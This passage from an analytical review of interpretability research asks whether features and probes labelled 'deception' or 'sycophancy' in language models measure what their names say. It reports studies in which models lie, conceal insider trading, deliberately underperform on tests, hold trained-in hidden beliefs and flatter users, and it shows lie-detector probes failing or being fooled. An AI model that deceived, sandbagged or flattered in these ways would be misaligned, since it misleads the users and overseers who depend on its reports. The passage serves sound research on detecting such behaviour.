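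They also searched for circuits, parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own. They found 85, and on average a circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons computed.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of perfectly matching explanations rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on more tasks at once, up to four, reduced the number of explanations. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one.

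Some of these disagreements are less serious than others. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm found in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network could hold two copies of a value. Two algorithms with different intermediate steps are harder to reconcile if both are supposed to describe the computation the network performs.

The networks were also tiny, but the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits. This doesn't establish how common the problem is in language models, but it means we can't safely assume that a larger network has only one explanation.

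Explanations that disagree can still be useful for predicting or controlling a model, as can rival SAE dictionaries. The disagreement matters if researchers want to change the model's training or use a feature on new kinds of input, because the explanations may then predict different results.

### Which assumptions do researchers state?

Lin and Liu argue that papers should state the assumptions that turn an intervention's effect into evidence for a particular mechanism. For interchange, one assumption is that the swap does not activate a dormant pathway. For steering with an SAE feature, researchers may need to assume that the feature is one of the network's own units and not a mixture of several. A successful intervention does not by itself test these assumptions.

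None of the ten papers in their audit had a section on such assumptions. Six partly discussed the assumptions, and four did not state them. Seven included no test that could have counted against their assumptions, and the other three included only partial tests. Five treated a score, such as the effect of an ablation, as support for a causal claim without separating it from the assumptions, and three did so in part. The other two, which did separate them, were studies of how these methods fail.

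Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is. In the larger audit of 30 papers, two coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details. They found no section on assumptions, but they would have missed one in the body of a paper. They counted between 19 and 26 papers that used a score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. The coders' agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was low, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

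One objection to Lin and Liu is that much interpretability research is engineering or description. A researcher can report that a feature is active on flattering texts without claiming that it causes flattery. Lin and Liu accept this and apply their requirement only to papers that make causal claims.

The reply holds if the conclusions don't go beyond the description. "This feature is active on flattering texts" needs no assumption about mechanism. "Adding this direction made these answers more flattering" is a narrow causal claim that the experiment tests directly. "The model flatters users because of this feature" is a broader claim that would need evidence from flattery that occurs without steering.

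## Do features and probes labelled "deception" measure deception?

Researchers need to define deception before testing whether a feature measures it. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) discusses the traditional definition, under which deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to believe something that is false and that the deceiver believes to be false.

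### Deception and its neighbours

This definition involves a belief, an aim and an act, and the act need not be a false statement. In Berger's example, an examiner at a hearing asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but he had also had personal accounts, and his answer implied that he hadn't.

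| Case | Is the statement false? | Does the speaker believe it is false? | Does the speaker aim to create a false belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading truth | No | No | Yes |
| Honest mistake | Yes | No | No |
| Fiction or role-play | Often | Often | No |
| Discussion of someone else's lie | No | No | No |
| Open refusal to answer | No statement | No statement | No |

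Withholding information is only sometimes deceptive. Someone who refuses to reveal a password deceives nobody, but a seller who praises a car without mentioning its faulty brakes may well be trying to create a false belief.

Many researchers study lies instead of deception, and some also drop the requirement that the speaker intend to deceive. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts any false statement that a model believes to be false as a lie, and notes that this is broader than everyday usage. This definition could include an actor's lines.

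For systems whose beliefs and intentions are in doubt, Berger cites an alternative definition from the philosopher Leonard Dung. A system deceives if its behaviour causes or maintains false beliefs and occurs because those beliefs serve the system's goals. This causal condition is hard to establish. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* shows why, using a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play, having learned that whining gets it into the garden. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. Only the poker player deceives strategically, which is the kind of deception that worries safety researchers most. To distinguish the dog from the poker player, we could check whether the behaviour changes when the audience is clearly sceptical. A model that developers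 have trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the dog.

### Does a lie detector need a model with beliefs?

A lie detector has to find a conflict between what a model states and what it believes, so it can work only if the model has beliefs. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) assumed for the sake of argument that models do have beliefs and asked whether existing methods could read them.

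Researchers trained classifiers to separate true statements from false ones using the activations of LLaMA 30B. At the last layer, classifiers trained on other subjects correctly classified 83% of scientific statements. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to 53%. The classifiers had probably learned something that accompanies truth in simple affirmative sentences.

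The labels are also a problem because they record whether a statement is true, not whether the model believes it. A probe that tracked the truth perfectly would be wrong about the model's beliefs whenever the model was mistaken.

Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs, which they regard as a largely empirical question. They reject several arguments that such models couldn't have them, since tracking the truth can help a system do other things. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they later proposed four conditions for a representation to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. The classifiers that failed on negation would fail the coherence condition, because they could rate both a statement and its denial as true.

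One reply is that we can attribute beliefs to a model without finding them inside it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* takes this view, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has a belief to the extent that assuming it does helps us predict its behavior. There is some evidence that this works. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models lie under pressure, found that larger models gave more consistent answers to related questions about what they believed. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) found that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs, and that inferred beliefs generally predict outputs better in more capable models.

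These replies make it reasonable to speak of a model lying, but they are less useful for finding a deception feature. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another, without having any component for them, because it finds each one through a general search of possible moves. Similarly, a model's behaviour might justify attributing a belief and an aim to it even if no direction in its activations corresponded to either. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) still lists whether current models have the states needed for lying, and how to identify them, among the field's open questions.

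### Features that respond to text about deception

A "deception" label can mean that a feature responds to text about deception, that it is active when the model deceives, or that the model uses it to deceive. The first large-scale results mainly supported the claim about text. Barez and colleagues recount that SAEs had been applied to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. Templeton and colleagues reported deception-related features that year and warned that having knowledge about lies is different from lying.

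*The Secret Agenda* tested the second claim a year later, in the game where models lied about their faction. The researchers had expected certain Gemma features to respond to the lies, including one labelled "deception and betrayal", but only one, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. This is less surprising if we read the labels as descriptions of topics, since a player who falsely claims to be a Liberal produces a sentence about political affiliation that doesn't mention deceit.

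The game is also ambiguous in the way role-play is, because bluffing is part of it. If the models were only playing along, then under a strict definition of deception it would be correct for the features not to activate. They would still have failed as a detector of false statements.

The same paper looked for a signal without relying on labels. The researchers gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and compared SAE activations for responses that made the trade with those for refusals. When they plotted the activations of many features together, the two groups separated, both in this model's SAE and in one for a smaller Llama.

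The unlabelled activations did carry a signal, but it wasn't clearly one of deception. The features that differed most in the smaller model concerned quantities in structured data, the regulation of securities markets, financial transactions and code for executing trades. A response that makes a trade contains more about trading than a refusal does, and making the trade is a different act from lying about it afterwards. The result, which the paper calls preliminary, supports a claim about compliance with trading rules, or possibly only about the subject matter of the responses.

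### Probes that predict when a model deceives

The best-known attempt to detect deception by the model itself is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the probe was trained. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues told a model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, then inserted the same factual statement as its response in both cases. The probe learned to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. It didn't use the last five tokens, where it becomes clear whether the statement is true, so it had to rely on something other than the truth of the finished sentence.

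The researchers then applied the probe to quite different situations, including concealing insider trading, deliberately doing badly on ability tests, and playing characters with a reason to lie. Its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary, harmless responses, the probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive ones.

That recall figure depended on how the researchers set the threshold. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set it at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the harmless responses. The method as described gives each response one average score and uses the 99th percentile of those averages. When they followed the described method, recall on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

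That would still be useful in some settings, but false alarms matter more when deception is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive. A probe with a recall of 73.2% and a false alarm rate of 1% would catch about 73 of them and also flag 999 honest responses, so only about 7% of the responses it flagged would be deceptive. Raising recall to 96% would increase that share to only about 9%. The false alarm rate may also be higher on other kinds of text. Natarajan and colleagues cite later work in which probes of this type often flagged harmless fiction and role-play.

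These results support the claim that the probe's score tends to be higher when a model produces responses that researchers classify as deceptive. They don't show what raises the score or whether those responses are deceptive.

### Too few known cases of deliberate deception

To validate a detector, researchers need cases where they know whether the model deceived on purpose. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that they don't yet have enough such cases.

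One MASK scenario casts the model as a secret service agent whose president asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, surrounded by descriptions of the agent's posture and steady voice, as in a novel. When the researchers told models in MASK scenarios that they could stop role-playing, the models almost always did. MASK would count the assurance as dishonest, but the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

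A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept saying it was Qwen and was hard to persuade otherwise. Asking it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. A researcher who compared Gemini's answers with and without the first prompt might record a lie, though Gemini may have been sincerely reporting its new belief.

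Researchers could train a detector using only cases where a model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. These cases are usually clear, but the detector might learn to recognise the written plan and miss deception that isn't written out. Training a model to deceive doesn't solve the problem either, since the model may learn only an automatic response, without any intention to deceive.

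Cooney and colleagues describe a circularity in testing lie detectors. To show that a model is lying, researchers have to show that it believes something other than what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore only test detectors on lies that some other method can already catch. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that others had trained to deceive or conceal something, and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

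They then trained 13 models of their own. Some treated every user as a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. When a user asked for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", one of these models used the feminine form of the verb and wrote in its reasoning that the user was female. This is better evidence that the model believed the user was female than the denial alone, because the belief also affected an unrelated task.

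The probe that had worked on prompted lies did badly on these models. Its median balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so its scores still tended to be higher for lies than for honest answers, but the threshold barely separated them. A probe that read the activations after the question "Did you lie?" had a balanced accuracy of 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the belief.

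The first probe also performed near chance when Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary model the same secret in a prompt, so training wasn't the only cause of its failure. But on more varied prompted lies, all the detectors tended to work better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but might still help in an audit that also uses other evidence.

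### What the probes may be tracking

A probe's training instructions affect its score far more than most other choices. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance on Gemma and 71.0% on a much larger Llama model. No other factor accounted for more than 6% in either model.

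With the original instructions, the average AUROC on ten sets of deceptive and honest responses was 0.689. On MASK questions about well-known facts it was 0.374, so the probe tended to give honest answers higher deception scores. The alternative instructions that did best overall averaged 0.721. Choosing the best instructions for each set, from a list covering types of deception such as bluffing and concealment, raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results.

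Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception takes many forms and that developers should match probes to the form they are worried about. They also think the probes capture an intention to deceive. But the training responses were identical and only the instructions differed, so a probe could equally have learned to recognise a kind of instruction, and the results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

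In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) separated some of these possibilities. They had three models answer factual questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A probe could distinguish the assistant's true answers from the character's false ones just by recognising the character prompt, so the researchers also placed both answers after the same character prompt. In another test, they paired a correct answer that broke a formatting instruction with a wrong answer that followed it. The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

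| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Trained on paired answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes could no longer identify true answers once the prompt stopped revealing them. The third still could, but it almost always gave a higher score to the answer that followed the formatting instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues built the new probe by adding questions that the model had been told to answer wrongly, so that the obedient answer in the training data was not always the true one.

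Its perfect score in the last column is therefore not very surprising, and its 0.976 with the character prompt is more informative. But other nuisances may remain. In a newer Gemma model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' tests for particular nuisances, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

The new probe also doesn't measure deception in the traditional sense. Von Klinski and colleagues call a statement a lie if it contradicts what the model would normally assert as an assistant, even if it fits the character the model is playing. They chose this definition because false information can harm users whatever its cause. The probe may be good at detecting statements that the assistant would reject, but these include dialogue that a novelist writes for a character who believes the Earth is flat.

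A low score can mislead as well. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which a model should report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same with allies and always opposite with rivals, so a probe trained to read the bit from conversations with allies can't distinguish the two. In a Gemma model that had learned through rewards to deceive every rival, this probe's AUROC for the true bit was 0.006, which means it ranked the two bit values almost perfectly in reverse.

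A second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, recovered the secret bit perfectly from the same activations, so the first probe's failure doesn't show that the model had hidden or lost the truth. The first probe had tracked something closer to the prescribed answer, for which its AUROC was 1 − 0.006 = 0.994. Jayabahu doesn't claim that this explains other failures. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so the second probe may have detected a copy of the bit from the prompt rather than anything like a belief.

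### Misleading truths

A probe that detected every false statement would still miss Bronston's answer. Berger tested how much this matters using 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that wasn't false. The probes had been trained to separate true statements from false ones, either as single sentences or as replies in a short dialogue. The table shows how often they flagged each kind of answer.

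| Model | Training text | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Single sentences | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Single sentences | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | Single sentences | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | Dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |

Training probes on dialogues helped them detect misleading but true statements in all three models and reduced false alarms. But it isn't clear that these probes came closer to measuring deception. In the training dialogues, every false statement was also a wrong answer to the question, so a probe might have learned to flag replies that don't answer the question. For example, one misleading answer to a question about what hippopotamuses eat was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. Such a probe would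 flag that answer, but it would also flag an honest reply from someone who misunderstood the question.

Berger suggests looking for a model's representations of what its listener believes. These would be closer to the definition of deception, since a deceiver has to intend to influence what someone else believes, and they could in principle distinguish a lie from a line in a play.

### Does the model use these directions to deceive?

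*The Secret Agenda* bears on the third claim because it reports that steering more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B failed to stop the model from lying. Steering a feature for bananas could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the method can work, at least for a topic. But the model's lying may still depend on many features together.

Some evidence suggests that information about deception is spread across many directions. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to distinguish deceptive arguments for wrong answers from honest ones, with accuracy above 90% in the best cases. They then repeatedly removed the direction they had found and looked for another, finding about 20 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in some larger models. Removing one direction might therefore change little. Later probes could have picked up wording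 or other differences between the arguments, so the count doesn't show that a model has 100 representations of deception.

The most encouraging causal results come from Luikham (2026), who compared two kinds of deception in Llama 3.1 70B in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*. The prompt either told the model to deceive or described a scenario that only gave it a reason to, in which case a language model judged whether it had deceived. Directions taken from the model's responses in the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Probes trained on instructed deception detected uninstructed deception with a balanced accuracy of 0.89, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on uninstructed deception.

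This is better evidence for the second claim than a test on instructed deception alone, but only for telling deceptive responses from honest ones. Probes trained on instructed examples correctly identified the type of deception in 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of uninstructed omissions, compared with 33% for guessing among the three categories.

Luikham then steered the model using the direction from instructed fabrication. On scenarios with no instruction to deceive, adding the direction raised the judge's average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100. Of the few responses that were fabrications without steering, subtracting the direction made 97% honest. Random directions of the same size made 35% honest on average, so more than a third of the effect could have come from disturbing the model in any direction.

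Here too, the directions that steered best were not the best for probing. They came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had begun to respond, where probes predicted uninstructed deception barely better than chance, with a balanced accuracy of 0.53. The directions for the two settings were also almost perpendicular there, with cosines of 0.05 and 0.01, yet steering with either one reduced deception.

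Luikham's experiments show that some directions can produce and suppress deceptive responses in this model. Like steering experiments in general, they do not show that the model normally relies on those directions. Subtracting a fixed amount of a direction may push a response towards honesty even if that direction did not make it deceptive. Removing only the amount already present would be a more direct test, especially if the model could still write fiction and keep a secret afterwards.

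## Is sycophancy one concept inside a model?

In psychology, the jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that two things differ because they have different names. According to Wikipedia, Edward Thorndike warned of the jingle fallacy in 1904, and Truman Kelley later named the pair.

Cronbach and Meehl's two researchers defined aggressiveness differently, so they would commit the jingle fallacy if they pooled their results. Theories of thinking may involve the jangle fallacy. Some contrast intuitive with deliberate thought and others contrast unconscious with conscious thought, but both may describe the same division.

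Sycophancy, roughly the habit of telling people what they want to hear, could involve either mistake.

### What researchers call sycophancy

Researchers have used the word for at least these behaviours:

- agreeing with a user's false claim
- giving up a correct answer when the user objects
- flattering the user or the user's work
- matching the user's politics or other opinions
- withholding criticism, or accepting a doubtful premise in a request for advice

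Some of these are very common. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study in which asking only "are you sure?" led models to change 46% of their answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks.

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed experts about the term in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and call it a "fragmented construct". According to *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (2026), 94.3% of the experts agreed that AI sycophancy is a problem, but their ratings of particular cases had an intraclass correlation of only 0.184, which means that about 18% of the variance in a single expert's ratings came from differences between the cases. If we treat that figure as a reliability, the attenuation formula implies that even a perfect sycophancy feature could correlate with one expert's ratings at no more than √0.184, or about 0.43.

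### Why agreement alone is no evidence

A model that agrees with a user may simply be right. If the user says that 18 − 12 = 6, the model should agree.

| | Model agrees | Model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | Genuine agreement | Incorrect disagreement |
| User is wrong | Sycophantic agreement, if the model knows better | Correct disagreement |

To find out whether the model knows better, researchers can first ask the question without mentioning the user's view.

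*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) presented Llama 3 8B with both sides of each topic in separate conversations, because opinions have no correct answer. The model agreed 90% of the time when the user said books are better than movies and disagreed about as often when the user preferred movies, so it seems to have had a stable preference for books. The first result alone would have looked sycophantic. On cats and dogs, the model agreed with whichever side the user took.

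A model that changes its answer because the user cites a reliable source may be doing the right thing, even if the source is mistaken. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses a benchmark that records whether each user claim is valid, so that graders don't penalise appropriate agreement. A full comparison would keep the question fixed and vary whether the user is right, which side they take, and how much evidence they offer.

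In Buchan's steering experiment, a direction built from the difference between agreeing and disagreeing reduced sycophantic agreement by 89% on average, but it also reduced agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. A test that used only false claims would have made the direction look specific to sycophancy.

### Separating agreement from praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise have separate directions. They used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple factual statements, and independently varied whether the user was right and whether the reply contained praise. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts and for which the right answer was at least 2.7 times as probable as the next most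 probable answer.

The direction for each behaviour was the average activation at the end of replies that showed it minus the average at the end of replies that didn't. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25, the cosine had fallen to about 0.07, though it rose somewhat in later layers. The praise direction's cosine with each of the other two stayed below 0.2. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

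The researchers then steered three of the models. The table shows the average change in the target behaviour across layers, in percentage points. The figure in brackets is the largest change in either of the other two behaviours.

| Direction | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 (1.0) | 10.4 (1.5) | 7.1 (0.6) |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 (0.4) | 4.1 (0.2) | 7.6 (2.2) |
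| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 (0.4) | 3.9 (0.0) | 38.8 (7.9) |

The effects were smaller on harder questions about common misconceptions, where Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation 49.8% of the time. Subtracting the sycophantic-agreement direction lowered that rate by 4.5 percentage points and lowered genuine agreement by 0.2 points.

These results rule out a single signal for agreement that works the same way whether or not the user is right. They don't establish two kinds of agreement, though, because sycophantic and genuine agreement also differ in whether the reply is true. Suppose the network has one direction $a$ for agreeing with the user and a perpendicular direction $t$ for giving a true answer. If the four cases in the grid are equally common, the subtraction gives, up to scale,

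$$v_{\text{syc}}=a-t,\qquad v_{\text{gen}}=a+t,\qquad \cos(v_{\text{syc}},v_{\text{gen}})=\frac{\lVert a\rVert^2-\lVert t\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert t\rVert^2}.$$

In early layers, before the network has computed whether the answer is true, $t$ is close to zero and the cosine is close to 1. Once $t$ is as long as $a$, the cosine is 0.

The steering results would also follow. Adding $a-t$ pushes the model towards agreement and towards falsehood. Both pushes favour the same reply when the user is wrong, but they cancel out when the user is right, so genuine agreement hardly changes. This is the rotation problem from factor analysis again, since "sycophantic agreement and genuine agreement" and "agreement and truth" can describe the same plane.

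The separation of praise from agreement doesn't have this problem, but the evidence for it is fairly artificial. The researchers added the praise to the replies themselves, so the praise direction may track complimentary words. They measured the effect of steering by having the model complete the phrase "you are ..." and classifying the result. This shows whether the model chose a flattering adjective, but doesn't test whether it would flatter anyone unprompted.

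### What one persona vector shows

Other researchers have steered sycophancy with a single direction. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced an automated way to find a direction for any trait from a description of it. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues explain the method in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026). One prompt tells the model to show the trait, and another tells it to do the opposite. A second model scores the replies, and the researchers discard those that make no sense or don't show the intended behaviour. The persona vector is the average activation over the remaining replies that show the trait, minus the average over those that don't.

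Moskvoretskii and colleagues adapted the method to OLMo-3 7B, which has many public training checkpoints. They extracted a sycophancy vector after only 0.22% of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Vectors from pretraining still steered the finished assistant, so the direction is not specific to one checkpoint.

A persona vector's success in steering sycophancy doesn't show that sycophancy is one construct. Suppose half of the sycophantic replies only agree with false claims, the other half only praise the user, and the model represents these behaviours as perpendicular directions of equal length. The persona vector will be the average of the two directions, with a cosine of 0.71 to each, and adding it will increase both behaviours. Vennemeyer and colleagues give essentially this explanation for why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as a whole.

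The mix of behaviors that a sycophancy vector captures depends on the prompts used to build it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the replies used to build their vector into types, and found that accepting a premise and avoiding direct criticism were more common than emotional validation. Different prompts might have produced a vector that captured more flattery.

The method also returns one direction for each name it receives. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied it to a list of 240 traits, including "dramatic" and "acerbic", and kept those whose prompts changed the replies enough. The number of traits kept does not show how many separate constructs the model has.

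More than one direction can also change the same behaviour. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two models with existing vectors for the roles of sceptic, judge and devil's advocate. These vectors were nearly perpendicular to a purpose-built sycophancy vector, with absolute cosines below 0.17, but on average they achieved 68% of its effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen3 32B. The Qwen figure is weaker evidence because random vectors also reduced sycophancy in that model.

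### Do other models divide sycophancy the same way?

In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared two kinds of sycophancy, giving in on facts and giving in on opinions. They looked for a double dissociation, a standard of evidence from research on brain damage. If one patient loses ability A but keeps B, and another loses B but keeps A, the abilities probably depend on different processes. The equivalent in a model would be changing each kind of sycophancy without changing the other.

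| | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe tested on the kind it was trained on (AUROC) | 0.93–0.98 | 0.91–0.92 |
| Probe tested on the other kind (AUROC) | 0.87–0.91 | 0.61–0.70 |
| Cosine between the steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |

Opinion and factual sycophancy look like nearly one concept in Gemma and like two in Llama. The separation in Llama was incomplete, since the opinion vector still moved factual sycophancy over a range of 11 percentage points, compared with 22 for the factual vector. The distinction was still useful, because steering Llama with two separate vectors reduced opinion sycophancy to 7%, while a combined vector reduced it to 14% at best.

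Some separations are less informative. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, prompted a Gemma 2 model to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. Probes distinguished the three motives perfectly from layer 14 onward. But each motive had its own prompt, and Noël's experiments on evaluation probes showed that a direction can depend strongly on its prompt. Without the persona prompts, probes still reached 96.7%, though the situations meant to provoke different motives also differ in content. The three motives shared a dominant direction, and removing the directions specific to one motive changed the model's predictions by less than 7%. We could describe this as three kinds of sycophancy or as one kind in three settings.

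A model may also have no usable linear direction for sycophancy. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports failing to find one for giving in under pushback.

### Sycophancy or ordinary updating?

The jangle fallacy is a risk too. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that agreeing with a user's false claim is largely a case of the more general behavior of revising an answer in response to new information.

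In one experiment, multiple-choice questions included suggested answers attributed to different sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a trustworthy source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. A model that seems less sycophantic may therefore just be less responsive to suggestions from anyone. Telling models that only a private grader would see the answer made little difference, which is hard to explain if they agree in order to please the user.

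Shapira and colleagues also removed a small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models. This made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources, while their other abilities stayed largely intact.

The two names still have separate uses, because sycophancy means giving the user's word more weight than it deserves. Models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, so some of the influence comes from the user being the source. But "sycophancy" would be a bad name for a feature that is active whenever a model changes its answer.

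### Do the behaviours rise and fall together across models?

If the behaviours had a common cause, we might expect models that show more of one to show more of the others. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured three kinds of sycophancy after pretraining, after finetuning on example conversations, and at the end of training. The table gives the scores in percent.

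| Model | Gives up a correct answer | Matches the user's opinion | Social sycophancy in advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 → 53.4 → 42.6 | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.7 | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 → 60.5 → 67.9 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 93.5 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.7 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 93.5 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 74.0 |

Over all of training, every model became less likely to give up a correct answer but more sycophantic on the other two measures, a difference that a single sycophancy score would hide. The pretrained models often gave malformed replies, so comparing only the later stages is fairer. In those stages, all three scores rose in OLMo, fell at least slightly in SmolLM3, and moved in different directions in Tülu, but three models are too few to settle the question.

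In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) averaged the behaviour of each of 80 models over many tasks, kept 79 features that reliably distinguished the models, and found six factors: planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. None of these is sycophancy, but the study could easily have missed a sycophancy factor, because the features recorded types of action and categories of words, and the researchers didn't test whether models gave in to false claims.

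Their results also show that a matching name can be misleading. The energetic factor correlated at only 0.07 with the models' own questionnaire scores for extraversion.

### Factors across models and directions within one

A clear sycophancy factor across models wouldn't show that any of them contained a sycophancy direction. Suppose three models agree with 10%, 30% and 50% of false claims, and praise the user in 10%, 30% and 50% of their replies. Across the models, the two behaviours are perfectly correlated, and one factor accounts for both. But within each model, praise could still be independent of agreement, so that in the third model, half of the replies that agree and half of those that don't would contain praise.

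For any two behaviours $x$ and $y$, measured reply by reply in several models $M$, the covariance has two parts:

$$\mathrm{cov}(x,y)=\mathrm{cov}\big(E[x\mid M],E[y\mid M]\big)+E\big[\mathrm{cov}(x,y\mid M)\big].$$

The first part comes from differences between the models' averages, and Zhao and colleagues' factor analysis uses only those differences. The second comes from variation within each model and is zero in this example. The model plays the same role here as education did in the journal survey. Developers who train a model to be agreeable may also train it to be complimentary, without the network using one mechanism for both.

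Conversely, one direction could control both behaviours in every model, but a factor analysis across models would find no common factor if all the models had the same average rate of each behaviour.

### One name or several?

To justify calling these behaviours by one name, researchers would have to show that a direction learned from one of them detects and changes the others within the same model. The direction should also not affect genuine agreement or warranted updating, and should work better than unrelated directions of the same size. The results from Gemma 3 come closest to meeting this standard, for sycophancy about facts and opinions. The same result in other models would support using the name more generally, but the results from Llama 3.1 already count against doing so.

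Researchers would need a double dissociation on texts that differ only in the behaviours being compared to justify giving sycophancy several names. Counting SAE features isn't enough, because a larger dictionary may split one feature into several. Evidence that the behaviours have different consequences would also help. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that models prompted to be sycophantic scored higher on both excitement and obsequiousness, but only excitement was associated with positive perceptions of the model, so a developer might want to reduce obsequiousness and keep some of the excitement.

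So far, the case for separate names is strongest for praise and agreement. Templeton and colleagues' label for their Claude feature, "sycophantic praise", is therefore better than "sycophancy". Their experiment gives no evidence that turning the feature off would stop Claude from agreeing with a false claim such as 18 − 12 = 5.
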